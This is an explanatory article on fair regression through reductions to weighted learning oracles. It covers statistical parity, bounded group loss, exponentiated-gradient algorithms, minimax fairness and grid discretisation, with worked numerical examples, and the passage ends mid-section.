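# Fair regression through repeated calls to an ordinary learner, and the role of the epsilon tolerance

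## What is fair regression, and what is a reduction?

Fair regression means predicting a number about people, such as a grade, a risk score or a salary, while limiting how much the predictions or their errors may differ between groups. For example, a university might want to predict each applicant's first-year grade average using past records of white and non-white students. It worries that a model fitted to those records will rank one group systematically lower, and also that the model will predict badly for the smaller group. These two concerns require different mathematical constraints.

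The data for each past student has three parts. X is the list of features: school grades, test scores and courses taken. A is the protected attribute, which labels the student's group, and the university wants fairness across these groups. A takes only a few values and may or may not also be one of the features. Y is the label, the grade average the student went on to earn, on a scale from 0 to 1 (a 3.0 out of 4 becomes 0.75). A predictor f turns the features into a number f(X), also between 0 and 1, and must come from a model class F, such as all linear models.

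A loss function ℓ(Y, f(X)) measures the error of each prediction. For the college-grade example, *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) uses half the squared error, (Y − f(X))²/2. The halving ensures that the loss never changes faster than the prediction or the label does, a property (1-Lipschitz continuity) that the paper's proofs rely on. The same theory applies to any bounded loss with this property, so it also covers logistic and quantile regression. Ordinary regression looks for the f in F with the lowest expected loss, E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], where E is the average over the population. Fair regression keeps this objective, which does not involve A, and adds a constraint that does.

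### Parity at every threshold

Much of the research on fair algorithms concerns yes/no decisions, where the natural way to compare groups is by the share of people who get a yes. Scores are harder to compare because whoever receives them can set the cutoff anywhere. But institutions tend to want scores. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that practitioners resist tools that recommend the decision outright, because these limit their autonomy.

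Suppose the two groups are equally large. In group a, half the people get a prediction of 0.4 and half get 0.9. In group b, half get 0.5 and half get 0.8. Both groups average 0.65. If the university admits everyone at or above 0.6, it admits half of each group, and the score looks fair. But if the scholarship office reuses the score with a cut-off of 0.85, half of group a qualifies and nobody in group b does. If the tutoring office writes to everyone below 0.45, it also reaches half of group a and nobody in group b.

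This predictor would have met the fairness conditions of several earlier methods. Calders et al. (2013), Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), and Komiyama et al. (2018) all used a small number of conditions, such as zero correlation between prediction and group. With two groups, zero correlation means that both groups have the same average prediction.

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, closes the gap by applying to every threshold z at once:

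P[f(X) ≥ z | A = a] = P[f(X) ≥ z] for every group a and every z in [0, 1]

This means that, for every z, the share of group a with predictions at or above z equals the share of the whole population with predictions at or above z. These shares determine the distribution of the predictions, so the condition is equivalent to independence of f(X) and A. Any yes/no rule made by thresholding f therefore also satisfies parity.

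Exact equality is a lot to demand, so the constrained problem has a tolerance, epsilon:

minimise E[ℓ(Y, f(X))] over f in F,

subject to |P[f(X) ≥ z | A = a] − P[f(X) ≥ z]| ≤ ε for every a and every z in [0, 1]

The 2019 paper lets each group have its own epsilon, but a single value keeps the formula readable. In the example, the largest gap is 0.25, at a cut-off of 0.85, where half of group a passes but only a quarter of the population does. The predictor is therefore admissible only if ε is at least 0.25. The gap between the two groups at that cut-off is 0.5, twice as large, because the definition compares each group with the whole population, and each group makes up half of it. Statisticians call the largest gap between two such curves the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Newer work uses small variations on this idea; for instance, *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (2026) uses the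 largest gap between the two groups directly, over all cut-offs.

*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri, 2026) argues that constraining the whole distribution can reduce accuracy and that many applications don't need it, so its method constrains only the tails. If the university were certain that only the scholarship and tutoring offices would ever use the score, it would gain nothing from parity in the middle of the range. The reason to require parity at every threshold is that the later uses are unknown, as they usually are to someone who builds a score for others.

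Parity constrains only the predictions and doesn't involve the true grades. This has some odd consequences, which *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) repeats from earlier critics. The university could comply by predicting carefully for group a and giving group b random numbers from the same distribution, or by predicting 0.65 for everybody. But if actual grades differ in distribution between the groups, a predictor that got every grade right would fail at ε = 0. Whether that failure is a defect depends on how far one trusts the grades. If they reflect unequal treatment, reproducing them perfectly is a doubtful goal.

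The closest legal analogue is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, which requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the most-selected group's. The rule may soon have less legal force, because as of October 2026 the commission is close to rescinding decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

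### A cap on each group's loss

The university's other worry was poor predictions for the smaller group. Bounded group loss addresses it by capping the average loss in every group at a level zeta:

minimise E[ℓ(Y, f(X))] over f in F,

subject to E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a

Suppose group b makes up a tenth of the students and has an average loss of 0.02, while group a has an average loss of 0.005. With half the squared error as the loss, these correspond to typical errors of 0.8 grade points (out of 4) in group b and 0.4 in group a. The overall loss of 0.0065 looks fine because group b has only a tenth of the weight. A limit of ζ = 0.01 on each group's average loss rules the predictor out, since group b exceeds it.

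The cap lets predictions differ between groups as much as the grades do. Unlike definitions that require equal accuracy for every group, it also lets the losses differ, as long as each stays under ζ. Under equal accuracy, a university that cannot predict well for group b has to predict worse for group a until the two match. Agarwal and colleagues call this an artificial decrease in performance and consider avoiding it an advantage of the cap.

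Neither constraint implies the other. A predictor that got every grade right would satisfy bounded group loss at any ζ, but could badly violate parity. Predicting 0.65 for everyone satisfies parity exactly, but the loss will exceed any reasonably tight ζ. Parity can always be met with a constant predictor, as long as the model class F contains constants, whereas there may be no model in F that brings group b's loss under the limit. The 2019 paper treats that outcome as a sign that the university needs more data on group b or more informative features for its members.

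### Oracles and reductions

Standard learning software minimises a loss. It generally does not accept a constraint on group shares or group losses, but it often accepts a weight for each example. The reductions approach imposes the constraint by changing the weights and labels, without modifying the software.

*Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks* (Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues, 2005) informally describes a reduction as a learning machine that solves one task using black-box access to a solver for another. It compares this with reductions in complexity theory, which are usually used to show that a problem is hard, whereas reductions in machine learning are used to get a solution. The textbook example is one-against-all, which can sort pictures into ten kinds by training a yes/no classifier for each kind and picking a kind whose classifier answers yes. *Learning Reductions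 that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) cites a bound showing that if the yes/no classifiers are wrong 1 per cent of the time on average, the ten-way answer is wrong at most 9 per cent of the time.

They also give the standard objection that a reduction can create subproblems its solver handles badly. For example, if three classes sit at the values 1, 2 and 3 of a single feature and the solver can draw only linear boundaries, no single cut separates class 2 from both classes 1 and 3, so one-against-all does poorly on a problem that looks trivial. Guarantees for reductions are therefore conditional. If the solver does well on the datasets it receives, the whole procedure does well on the original task.

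The literature's word for the solver is oracle. An oracle takes a weighted dataset and returns the best model in its class. Fair regression uses three kinds:

- Weighted risk minimisation returns the f in F with the smallest Σ Wᵢ ℓ(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ)), where Wᵢ is a non-negative weight on student i. This is ordinary training with the university's own loss, except that some students count for more.
- Weighted least squares returns the f with the smallest Σ Wᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))². Software for it is so common that it is worth having as an option even when the loss of interest is a different one.
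- Cost-sensitive classification returns a yes/no classifier h. Each example carries a number Cᵢ, the cost of answering 1 minus the cost of answering 0, and the oracle minimises Σ Cᵢ h(Xᵢ). An example with Cᵢ = −0.3 favours the answer 1. Any weighted classifier can do this job: give the example the label 1 and the weight 0.3.

Real software often only approximates an oracle. A least-squares fit of a linear model finds the true minimum, but finding the linear classifier with the lowest cost is much harder. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues minimised a convex substitute, the hinge loss.

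### Prices, a game and a mixture

The Lagrangian is the device that turns constraints into weights. It adds to the objective a charge for each constraint, and for bounded group loss it reads

L(f, λ) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))] + Σₐ λₐ (E[ℓ(Y, f(X)) | A = a] − ζ)

Each multiplier λₐ ≥ 0 sets the penalty per unit by which group a's loss exceeds the limit. Once the multipliers are fixed, minimising L over f is a weighted fit in which members of groups with larger multipliers count for more, and this takes a single call to an oracle.

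We don't know the right multipliers in advance, but we can find them by treating L as the payoff in a two-player zero-sum game. One player chooses the predictor to minimize L, and the other chooses the multipliers to maximize it. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own choice, and the predictor solves the constrained problem up to a small error caused by capping the sum of the multipliers at B. The reductions algorithm plays this game over many rounds, raising the multiplier on whichever constraint the current predictor violates.

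A single model may not be enough for an equilibrium, so the first player may choose a randomised predictor, which assigns probabilities to a set of models and draws one of them for each prediction. Its loss is the weighted average of the models' losses, and its gap at any threshold is the weighted average of their gaps there. If one model has loss 0.005 and a worst gap of 0.2, and a constant predictor has loss 0.009 and no gap, an equal mix of the two has loss 0.007 and a worst gap of 0.1. F may contain no single model with that loss and gap.

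### From yes/no decisions to scores

*On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (2024) dates the study of reductions in learning theory to the 1980s, when researchers mostly asked whether they could map a class of concepts they wanted to learn into one they already knew how to learn. More practical work on reductions developed in the 2000s. The project page *Machine Learning Reductions* lists a 2003 method for turning weighted classification into plain classification, a 2005 method for doing squared-loss regression with a classifier, and others for ranking and structured outputs.

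One item on that list closely anticipates fair regression. In *Predicting Conditional Quantiles via Reduction to Classification* (2012, first presented in 2006), Langford, Oliveira and Zadrozny predict a number by asking yes/no questions about it. To estimate a median on a scale from 0 to 1, they train a classifier for each threshold to predict whether the median lies above it, and average the answers. If 62 of 100 evenly spaced thresholds get a yes, the prediction is 0.62. Using n thresholds instead of a continuum adds 1/n to the error bound. They used 100 classifiers in their experiments, but about 50 were enough on the two datasets for which they plotted progress.

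Agarwal and colleagues applied reductions to fairness in their 2018 paper, after presenting a first version at a workshop in 2017. Until then, practitioners could either build a fairness condition into one particular learning method, often in a weakened form such as zero correlation, or treat the learner as a black box and alter the data beforehand or the predictions afterwards. The 2018 method also treats the learner as a black box, but it enforces the constraint during training, through a sequence of cost-sensitive classification problems. It handles any fairness definition that can be written as linear inequalities on group averages, and on four datasets it generally matched or beat the alternatives tested.

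Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai extended the idea in 2018 to general functions of the groups' losses. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) describes their oracle as minimising a weighted sum of those losses. Their framework covers bounded group loss, for which the 2019 fair regression paper added a faster algorithm and guarantees about people outside the training data.

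Parity was harder to handle for a continuous prediction. With a yes/no decision and two groups, parity within a tolerance requires four inequalities, because each group's share of yes answers can be neither too far above the population's nor too far below it. With a score, the same inequalities must hold at every threshold z between 0 and 1, so there are uncountably many of them, and each needs a multiplier. No computer can store that many multipliers. The 2018 bound on the number of rounds also grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so it gives no finite limit for an infinite set.

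A finite dataset does not remove the problem by itself. For one fixed model and n students, the shares change only at the n predicted values, so n thresholds would be enough. But the algorithm searches over many models, and each has its own n values. Agarwal and colleagues solved this by rounding predictions down to a grid of N evenly spaced thresholds and imposing parity only at those thresholds, which adds at most 1/N to the expected loss.

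## How can repeated weighted fits cap the loss of every group?

Bounded group loss is the easier of the two constraints to enforce by reduction. It requires only two limits for a dataset with two groups, whereas parity requires one at every threshold. The limits also apply to the loss that the oracle already minimises, so the predictions do not need to be divided into a grid.

### How a multiplier becomes a weight

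Take n students, of whom nₐ belong to group a. On this dataset the Lagrangian is

L(f, λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ)) + Σₐ λₐ [(1/nₐ) Σ_{i in a} ℓ(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ)) − ζ]

The loss of a student in group a appears twice, once in the overall average with the coefficient 1/n and once in the group's average with the coefficient λₐ/nₐ. Write pₐ = nₐ/n for the group's share of the students. The two coefficients then add up to

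1/n + λₐ/nₐ = (1/n)(1 + λₐ/pₐ)

The remaining term, −λₐζ, does not depend on f. So for fixed multipliers, the best f minimises the ordinary loss with each student in group a weighted by 1 + λₐ/pₐ. A single call to the weighted risk minimisation oracle returns this f.

Dividing by pₐ makes the same multiplier raise weights more in a small group than in a large one. A multiplier of 0.2 doubles each student's weight in a group that makes up 20 per cent of the data, but raises it by a quarter in a group that makes up 80 per cent.

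### An example with one constant prediction

Suppose 80 per cent of the students are in group a and all have the label 0.2, while the other 20 per cent are in group b and all have the label 0.8. The model has no features, so it predicts the same constant u for everyone. The loss is half the squared error, (y − u)²/2, so the best u for any set of weights is the weighted average of the labels.

An ordinary fit gives u = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. This is 0.12 from group a's label and 0.48 from group b's, so the group losses are 0.0072 and 0.1152.

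Now both groups have a loss limit of ζ = 0.08. Group a is already far below it. Group b's loss falls to 0.08 when u reaches 0.4, and raising u further would only increase the overall loss, so the solution is u = 0.4. Doubling group b's weight gives this value, since (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8)/1.2 = 0.4. A weight of 2 corresponds to a multiplier of 0.2.

| Limit ζ | Multiplier on b | Weight of each student in b | u | Loss in a | Loss in b | Overall loss |
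|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.0072 | 0.1152 | 0.0288 |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.0200 | 0.0800 | 0.0320 |
| 0.045 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.0450 | 0.0450 | 0.0450 |

Reducing group b's loss by about 0.035 raises the overall loss by 0.0032. Reducing it by the same amount again raises the overall loss by another 0.013, about four times as much.

### The algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues' 2019 algorithm for bounded group loss finds the right multipliers by trial, because a formula like this one can't give them when there are many features and several groups. Its inputs are the data, a limit for each group, the multiplier bound B and the stopping accuracy ν. It keeps a running score θₐ for each group, starting at zero, and repeats five steps.

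1. Turn the scores into multipliers: λₐ = B exp(θₐ) / (1 + Σ exp(θ)), where the sum runs over all groups. The 1 in the denominator allows the multipliers to add up to less than B. If every score is very negative, they are all close to zero.
2. Call the oracle with the weights 1 + λₐ/pₐ. The result is this round's model, f_t.
3. Form the candidate answer, a randomised predictor that gives each of the t models found so far the probability 1/t. Average the multipliers of the t rounds in the same way.
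4. Work out how much each player of the game could gain by changing its own choice while the other's average stays fixed. The best alternative for the multiplier player is to put all of B on the group that exceeds its limit by the most, or to set every multiplier to zero if no group exceeds its limit. Finding the best alternative for the predictor player takes one more weighted fit, at the averaged multipliers. If both gains are below ν, stop.
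5. Otherwise add η × (loss of f_t in group a − ζ) to each score θₐ, with a step size of η = ν/(2B), and return to step 1.

Steps 5 and 1 together are the exponentiated-gradient update. The bracket in step 5 is the gradient of the Lagrangian with respect to λₐ, and step 1 exponentiates it. As a result, the multiplier for a group that stays over its limit grows by a factor each round rather than by a fixed amount.

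Agarwal and colleagues had used this update in their 2018 work on classification, following a scheme Freund and Schapire published in 1996. If one player updates this way and the other always gives its best response, the averages of their choices approach an equilibrium. The algorithm returns the average rather than the last model because single rounds can overshoot. The argument carried over from classifiers to regression models without a new proof because it needs only that losses and constraints are bounded and that a mixture's value is the average of its members' values. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) checks the same properties for decisions with more than two possible answers.

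In the example, let B = 1 and ν = 0.01. All scores start at zero, so the first round sets both multipliers to 1/3. Each student in group a gets a weight of about 1.42 and each student in group b about 2.67, and the fit is u = 0.392. Group b's loss is 0.0832, slightly over the limit of 0.08, while group a's is 0.0184. The multiplier player could gain about 0.023, more than ν, by setting group b's multiplier to 1 and group a's to 0, so the algorithm continues.

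Over the next rounds, group a's multiplier shrinks because its loss is well below the limit. This raises u above 0.4 and brings group b's loss under the limit, so group b's multiplier also starts to fall. Both gains drop below 0.01 while the averaged multipliers are still roughly 0.1 for group a and 0.4 for group b, so the algorithm stops well before they reach the exact solution of 0 and 0.2. A smaller ν would bring them closer but would take more rounds. Progress is slow because η is only 0.005, and group a's score falls by about 0.0003 in the first round.

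Fairlearn is an open-source Python library that implements these reductions. As of version 0.7, bounded group loss was the only regression constraint they supported, according to Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide. By default, Fairlearn runs at most 50 rounds. After each round, it solves a small linear programme to find the best mixture of the models found so far, instead of giving them equal probabilities. The setting name `eps` is misleading because, since version 0.5, it has determined only the bound on the multipliers. The user enters the limit ζ separately, as `upper_bound`.

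### When no model meets the limit

In the example, u = 0.5 is 0.3 away from both labels and gives each group a loss of 0.045. Any other constant is further from one of the two labels. Randomising doesn't help, because the squared error is convex. An equal mix of 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, gives each group an average loss of 0.05. So a limit below 0.045 is impossible to meet.

Without the bound B, the multipliers would grow forever when the limits can't all be met. With the bound, the game still has an equilibrium and the algorithm still stops, so it needs a separate check at the end. It returns the mixture only if every group's loss is at most ζ + (1 + 2ν)/B, and otherwise reports that the problem is infeasible. The check allows the extra (1 + 2ν)/B because capped multipliers can leave a small violation even when the limits are achievable.

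This makes the check quite weak when B is small. With B = 1 the allowance is larger than 1, and since no loss can exceed 1, the algorithm never reports infeasibility. If the user asks for ζ = 0.04 in the example, the best constant misses the limit by 0.005, and B has to be above 200 for the check to detect this. A larger B also means more rounds. A report of infeasibility is therefore good evidence that the limits are out of reach, but a returned model is weak evidence that they are achievable, so it is safer to look at the group losses directly.

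If the loss limit is infeasible, the group whose loss is too high may need more data or more informative features. A simple way to choose between these is to fit a model to that group alone. If that model's training loss is still above the limit, no reweighting of the full dataset can succeed with the same model class. The features may not distinguish students who go on to earn different grades, or the model class may be too simple. Collecting data on more students with the same features will not solve this, although it may make it safe to fit a richer model class.

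If the separate model does meet the limit, the difficulty is that one model has to fit all the groups. This happens in the example, where each group alone could have a loss of zero. Adding a single feature that distinguishes the groups would solve the problem completely there. If the training loss is fine but the loss on new students from the group is too high, the obvious remedy is more data on that group.

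### Why a cap is different from equal losses

At the tightest feasible limit in the example, both groups end up with the same loss, but caps don't equalise losses in general. If everyone in group a instead had the label 0.5, while half of group b had 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the constant 0.5 would be the best prediction for both groups, with a loss of zero in group a and 0.045 in group b. Moving u in either direction adds the same amount to both losses, so no constant makes them equal. A model that could see group membership could equalise them by predicting 0.2 or 0.8 for everyone in group a, but this would not help group b. A cap of 0.045 allows the model to keep predicting 0.5 for group a.

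*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) separates the two situations by whether the groups are balanced, meaning that neither has the lower loss under the other's best model. For a family of models that includes linear regression, the paper proves that varying the relative weight of two balanced groups produces every best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. If the groups are unbalanced, reweighting may miss some of these trade-offs. The altered example is unbalanced because group a has the lower loss under group b's best constant. In such a case, no choice of non-negative weights makes the losses equal.

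A cap is also easier to compute with than an equality constraint. Its multipliers are never negative, so every weight is at least 1 and weighted least squares stays a convex problem with an exact solution. An equality constraint can need a negative multiplier. With λ = −0.3 on a group that makes up 20 per cent of the data, each member's weight is −0.5, so a worse prediction for that person lowers the total weighted loss. Squared error with negative weights is no longer convex, and ordinary least-squares software can't be relied on to minimise it.

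### Minimising the worst group's loss

A user may not know what limit to set. Minimax group fairness avoids the choice by making the largest group loss as small as possible. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro proposed it for classification in 2020. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) gave algorithms with convergence proofs that also cover regression. These algorithms use the same weighted oracle as bounded group loss.

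The first algorithm, MinimaxFair, initially gives each group a total weight equal to its share of the data, so the first model is the ordinary fit. After each round it multiplies a group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), and it returns an equal mixture of all the models. In the first version of the constant-prediction example, the first model predicts u = 0.32 and the second, with a step size of 1, predicts u = 0.331. Group b gains weight relative to group a until the two groups have equal total weight. Each student in b then counts four times as much as a student in a, and the model predicts u = 0.5.

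The problem can't be infeasible here, because it sets no limit on the group losses. The largest group loss of the solution is the smallest limit that the model class can meet, which is more useful to know than that a particular limit can't be met.

The second algorithm, MinimaxFairRelaxed, solves the bounded group loss problem. It uses the same weighted fit as Agarwal and colleagues but a simpler update, which adds η × (group loss − limit) to each multiplier and resets negative results to zero. Diana and colleagues run the two algorithms in sequence. MinimaxFair gives the smallest feasible limit, the ordinary fit gives the largest limit worth considering, and MinimaxFairRelaxed is then run with limits between those two, which are 0.045 and 0.1152 in the example.

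Agarwal and colleagues tested only statistical parity in their 2019 paper, so the experiments by Diana and colleagues matter for bounded group loss. Those experiments used linear regression, for which the oracle is exact, on two datasets.

The first dataset describes 1,594 US communities, and the task is to predict violent crime. Communities are grouped by their largest racial group. The ordinary fit had its lowest mean squared error, 0.005, in the white communities and its highest in the black ones. The paper gives the highest error as 0.3, which may be a misprint, since it would mean a typical error of about 0.55 on a label that runs from 0 to 1. MinimaxFair reduced the largest group error to just under 0.02. Three groups ended with nearly the same error, and the error for white communities was slightly lower.

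So the improvement raised the white communities' error to several times its original value. Minimax fairness accepts such a loss when it helps the worst-off group. It causes less needless loss than requiring equal errors, but it can still greatly increase the error of the group that is easiest to predict. Running MinimaxFairRelaxed at intermediate limits gave a smooth convex curve between overall error and largest group error, so a user could choose a compromise between the two. All of these errors are on the training data.

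The second dataset covers 8,760 hours of bicycle hire in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. It has no fairness issue, but it allowed a direct comparison with the equal-error method because the weights happened to stay nonnegative. The only difference between the two solutions was that equalizing errors raised the error in winter and autumn to the level of the worst season, without lowering it in spring or summer. Diana and colleagues also held back a quarter of the hours for testing, and the minimax model's test errors were almost identical to its training errors in every season.

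In a classification experiment on COMPAS, a dataset of arrests in Florida, requiring equal errors did even worse. Every group's error was 0.38 to 0.39 under the equal-error model, while the largest group error under the minimax model was about 0.325, so every group did better under the minimax model. But the classification oracle was only a heuristic, so the gap may partly reflect how much imperfect fits hurt each method.

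Minimax methods sometimes cannot improve on ordinary training. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a fairness toolkit, describes models that already minimise the worst group's loss after ordinary training, so minimax methods return solutions indistinguishable from the ordinary fit. Before running many rounds, one can quickly check for this by comparing each group's loss with the loss of a model fitted to that group alone.

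### From a few groups to very many

So far each student has belonged to one group, but a university may also care about overlapping groups, such as women, older students and older women. Diana and colleagues show that the weight formula barely changes: a student's weight is 1 plus the sum of λₖ/pₖ over every group k that includes the student. The model does not need group membership as an input. They point out that this matters in fields such as credit and insurance, where using a protected attribute as a feature can be illegal.

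This works as long as someone can list the groups and keep a multiplier for each. It fails when the collection is enormous, such as all groups that a small decision tree over the features can describe. Multi-group learning addresses this case but has a different aim, which is to find one predictor that does nearly as well on every group as the best model in the class for that group. In the original constant-prediction example, that means matching 0.2 on group a and 0.8 on group b. No constant can do this, so the predictor must come from outside the class and be able to tell from the features who is in which group. Multi-group learning sets no absolute limit that could turn out to be infeasible, so if even the best model for a group is poor, it allows a poor result that a cap would rule out.

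Until recently, the algorithms that needed the fewest samples had to track every pair of a group and a model. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, replaces this with calls to an oracle for empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which finds the model with the lowest loss on the training data. The number of samples grows as (d_G + d_H)/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where d_G and d_H measure the richness of the group class and the model class, and ε is the permitted excess loss, not the parity tolerance. Okoroafor also proves that, for a broad range of classes, no learner can succeed with substantially fewer samples, even with unlimited computing power.

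This oracle is more demanding than the one in bounded group loss because it must choose a group and a model jointly. Okoroafor shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient general method can build it from one oracle for groups and another for models.

An ordinary oracle for the model class is enough, however, if each person belongs to at most k groups and the algorithm can list them. Suppose the groups come from fixing the values of any subset of three attributes, such as sex, race and disability. Each person then belongs to 2³ = 8 groups. The algorithm can ignore any group that makes up less than ε of the population, because such a group contributes at most ε to the weighted excess loss. At most k/ε groups remain. The algorithm fits one model for each group that appears often enough in a sample, which takes at most 2k/ε oracle calls, or 1,600 for k = 8 and ε = 0.01. It then combines these models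 using sleeping experts, a method in which a group's model counts only in predictions for members of that group.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups because it weights each group's excess loss by the group's share of the population. With ε = 0.01, a group that makes up 5 per cent of people could still have an average loss 0.2 above that of its best model. Okoroafor also considers only yes/no labels, so the result does not directly give a method for fair regression.

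*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) also uses sleeping experts, for finite classes of groups and models. When a group satisfies a technical requirement called the Bernstein condition, the bound on its excess loss is roughly proportional to one over the expected number of its members in the data. The usual bound shrinks only with the square root of that number, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts the usual bound by a factor of ten and the faster one by about a hundred.

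## How does parity of predictions become a classification problem?

Reweighting was enough for bounded group loss because the constraint used the same loss as the objective. Statistical parity ignores the labels and depends only on which side of each threshold a prediction falls. A heavier weight pulls the model towards a student's own label, which may lie on either side. Agarwal and colleagues therefore rewrote both the loss and the constraint in terms of whether a student's prediction is at least z, for each z in a fixed list of thresholds. This turns fair regression into a fair classification problem, which their 2018 algorithm could already solve.

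### From every cut-off to N cut-offs

The method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into N equal steps of width α = 1/N and places a threshold at the end of each step. With N = 4, the thresholds are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The 2019 experiments used N = 40, which gives steps of 0.025, or a tenth of a grade point on the four-point scale.

If every prediction is rounded down to the nearest multiple of α, parity at the grid thresholds guarantees parity at every cut-off from 0 to 1. With N = 4, for example, a rounded prediction is at least 0.6 exactly when it is at least 0.75, because no rounded prediction lies in between. The gap at any other cut-off is therefore the same as the gap at the next grid threshold above it. With two inequalities per group at each threshold, two groups and 40 thresholds give 2 × 2 × 40 = 160 inequalities.

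Without the rounding, parity at the grid thresholds would not guarantee parity at cut-offs between them. Suppose a model predicts 0.51 for everyone in group a and 0.74 for everyone in group b. With N = 4, the two groups have identical shares at every grid threshold, yet at a cut-off of 0.6 everyone in group b passes and nobody in group a does. Rounding down removes this disparity by giving everyone the same prediction, 0.5, but it also discards the difference between the original predictions.

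Rounding never breaks a constraint that the original predictor satisfied. At any grid threshold z, the rounded prediction is at least z exactly when the original prediction is, so the share of predictions at or above z stays the same in every group. The only loss from rounding is some accuracy.

To bound that price, Agarwal and colleagues define a discretised loss:

ℓ_α(y, u) = ℓ(y̲, ⌊u⌋ + α/2)

Here ⌊u⌋ is the prediction u rounded down to the grid, and y̲ is the label y replaced by a nearby value from a list of at most 2N labels. Adding α/2 moves the rounded prediction to the middle of its grid step. The prediction and the label each change by at most α/2, and the loss changes by at most the sum of these changes, so ℓ_α differs from ℓ by at most α.

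By Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper, the best solution of the discretised problem has an expected loss at most α above that of any predictor that meets the original constraints. It also stays within the tolerance at every z, on or off the grid. Agarwal and colleagues give no proof of the theorem. The natural way to prove it is to compare the true and discretised losses twice, once for the discretised solution and once for its competitor. Each comparison can add α/2 for rounding the prediction and another α/2 for rounding the label. If the labels need no rounding, as with yes/no labels, the total is α. Otherwise, this argument gives only a bound of 2α for a general loss, which still shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

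Both figures are pessimistic for squared error. At N = 40 the bound is 0.025, whereas the total loss in the earlier example with a small second group was 0.0065. If a model's errors average zero at each predicted value, as they roughly do for a good ordinary fit, then moving every prediction to the middle of its step adds at most (α/2)²/2 to the loss, or about 0.00008. Parity moves predictions away from values where the errors average zero, so the grid can add more loss than this, but there is no reason to expect anything close to 0.025.

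Later work on fair regression also uses a grid. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, prove that a grid of K points adds at most a constant times b²/K to the squared error when outcomes lie between −b and b. This bound is again proportional to the step size.

A finer grid also has drawbacks. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) notes that adding grid points allows more accurate predictors but also adds constraints to enforce. In the method of Charpentier and colleagues, which adjusts a fitted model using m people without labels, the bound on the parity violation includes a term proportional to K²/m. With 40 grid points, m has to be well above 1,600 before that term becomes small. For the reduction, a finer grid mainly increases computing time. Going from one threshold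 to 40 with two groups only about triples the logarithmic bound on the number of rounds, but one way of carrying out each round needs a dataset N times as large.

A user who knows which cut-offs matter can use fewer constraints. Charpentier and colleagues define fairness this way, requiring specified shares at a few chosen thresholds or quantiles. They point out that pay-gap reporting rules in the EU and the UK focus on medians and quartiles. The reduction could do something similar by keeping the full grid for the loss and attaching multipliers only at the relevant thresholds, but it would then give no guarantee at the others.

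### The loss as a sum of yes/no costs

The constraints now involve only yes/no answers. The loss has to take the same form before a classifier can handle both.

Take a student with label y, already rounded, and raise the prediction u from 0. The discretised loss stays constant until u reaches a threshold, where it jumps by a fixed amount. The loss at u is therefore the starting loss plus all the jumps so far:

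ℓ_α(y, u) = ℓ(y, α/2) + Σ_z [ℓ(y, z + α/2) − ℓ(y, z − α/2)] · 1{u ≥ z}

The sum runs over the N thresholds, and 1{u ≥ z} equals 1 if u is at least z and 0 otherwise. The sum telescopes because the first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, leaving the loss in the middle of the last step reached.

Multiplying each jump by N gives the cost of answering yes at threshold z:

c(y, z) = N [ℓ(y, z + α/2) − ℓ(y, z − α/2)]

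A jump covers a distance of 1/N, so c is a rate of change and lies between −1 and 1. A negative cost means that passing z brings the prediction closer to the label. Now turn the model f into a classifier h_f that takes a student and a threshold together, with h_f(x, z) = 1 if f(x) ≥ z and 0 otherwise. The loss becomes

ℓ_α(y, f(x)) = ℓ(y, α/2) + (1/N) Σ_z c(y, z) h_f(x, z)

The first term does not depend on the model, so minimising the discretised loss is the same as minimising the average cost of the classifier's answers over all students and thresholds.

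Lemma 1 in the 2019 paper states that the expected cost of h_f, with the threshold drawn uniformly from the grid, equals the expected discretised loss of the rounded predictor plus a constant. It also states that h_f and the rounded predictor have the same parity gap for every group at every grid threshold. Both equalities also hold for randomised predictors. The algorithm can therefore search over ordinary unrounded models, for which software exists, and round only the final predictions.

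For half the squared error the cost is very simple. The difference of the two squares is

[(z + α/2 − y)² − (z − α/2 − y)²]/2 = α(z − y)

and multiplying by N leaves c(y, z) = z − y. A threshold far below the label has a large negative cost, a threshold at the label costs nothing, and one far above it has a large positive cost.

The top threshold is an exception. At z = 1 the point z + α/2 lies outside the prediction range, and Agarwal and colleagues treat any prediction above 1 as 1. The last jump therefore covers only half a step, and its cost is

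c(y, 1) = (1 − y)/2 − α/8

The costs depend on the loss. With half the absolute error, the loss for estimating a median, the cost of predicting yes is −1/2 at thresholds clearly below the label and 1/2 at thresholds clearly above it. All those thresholds have equal weight, as they did when Langford, Oliveira and Zadrozny predicted medians with a series of plain classifiers.

### Why one model has to answer at every threshold

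Averaging the answers of separately trained classifiers, as Langford and colleagues did, can produce predictions that violate parity even if every classifier is fair.

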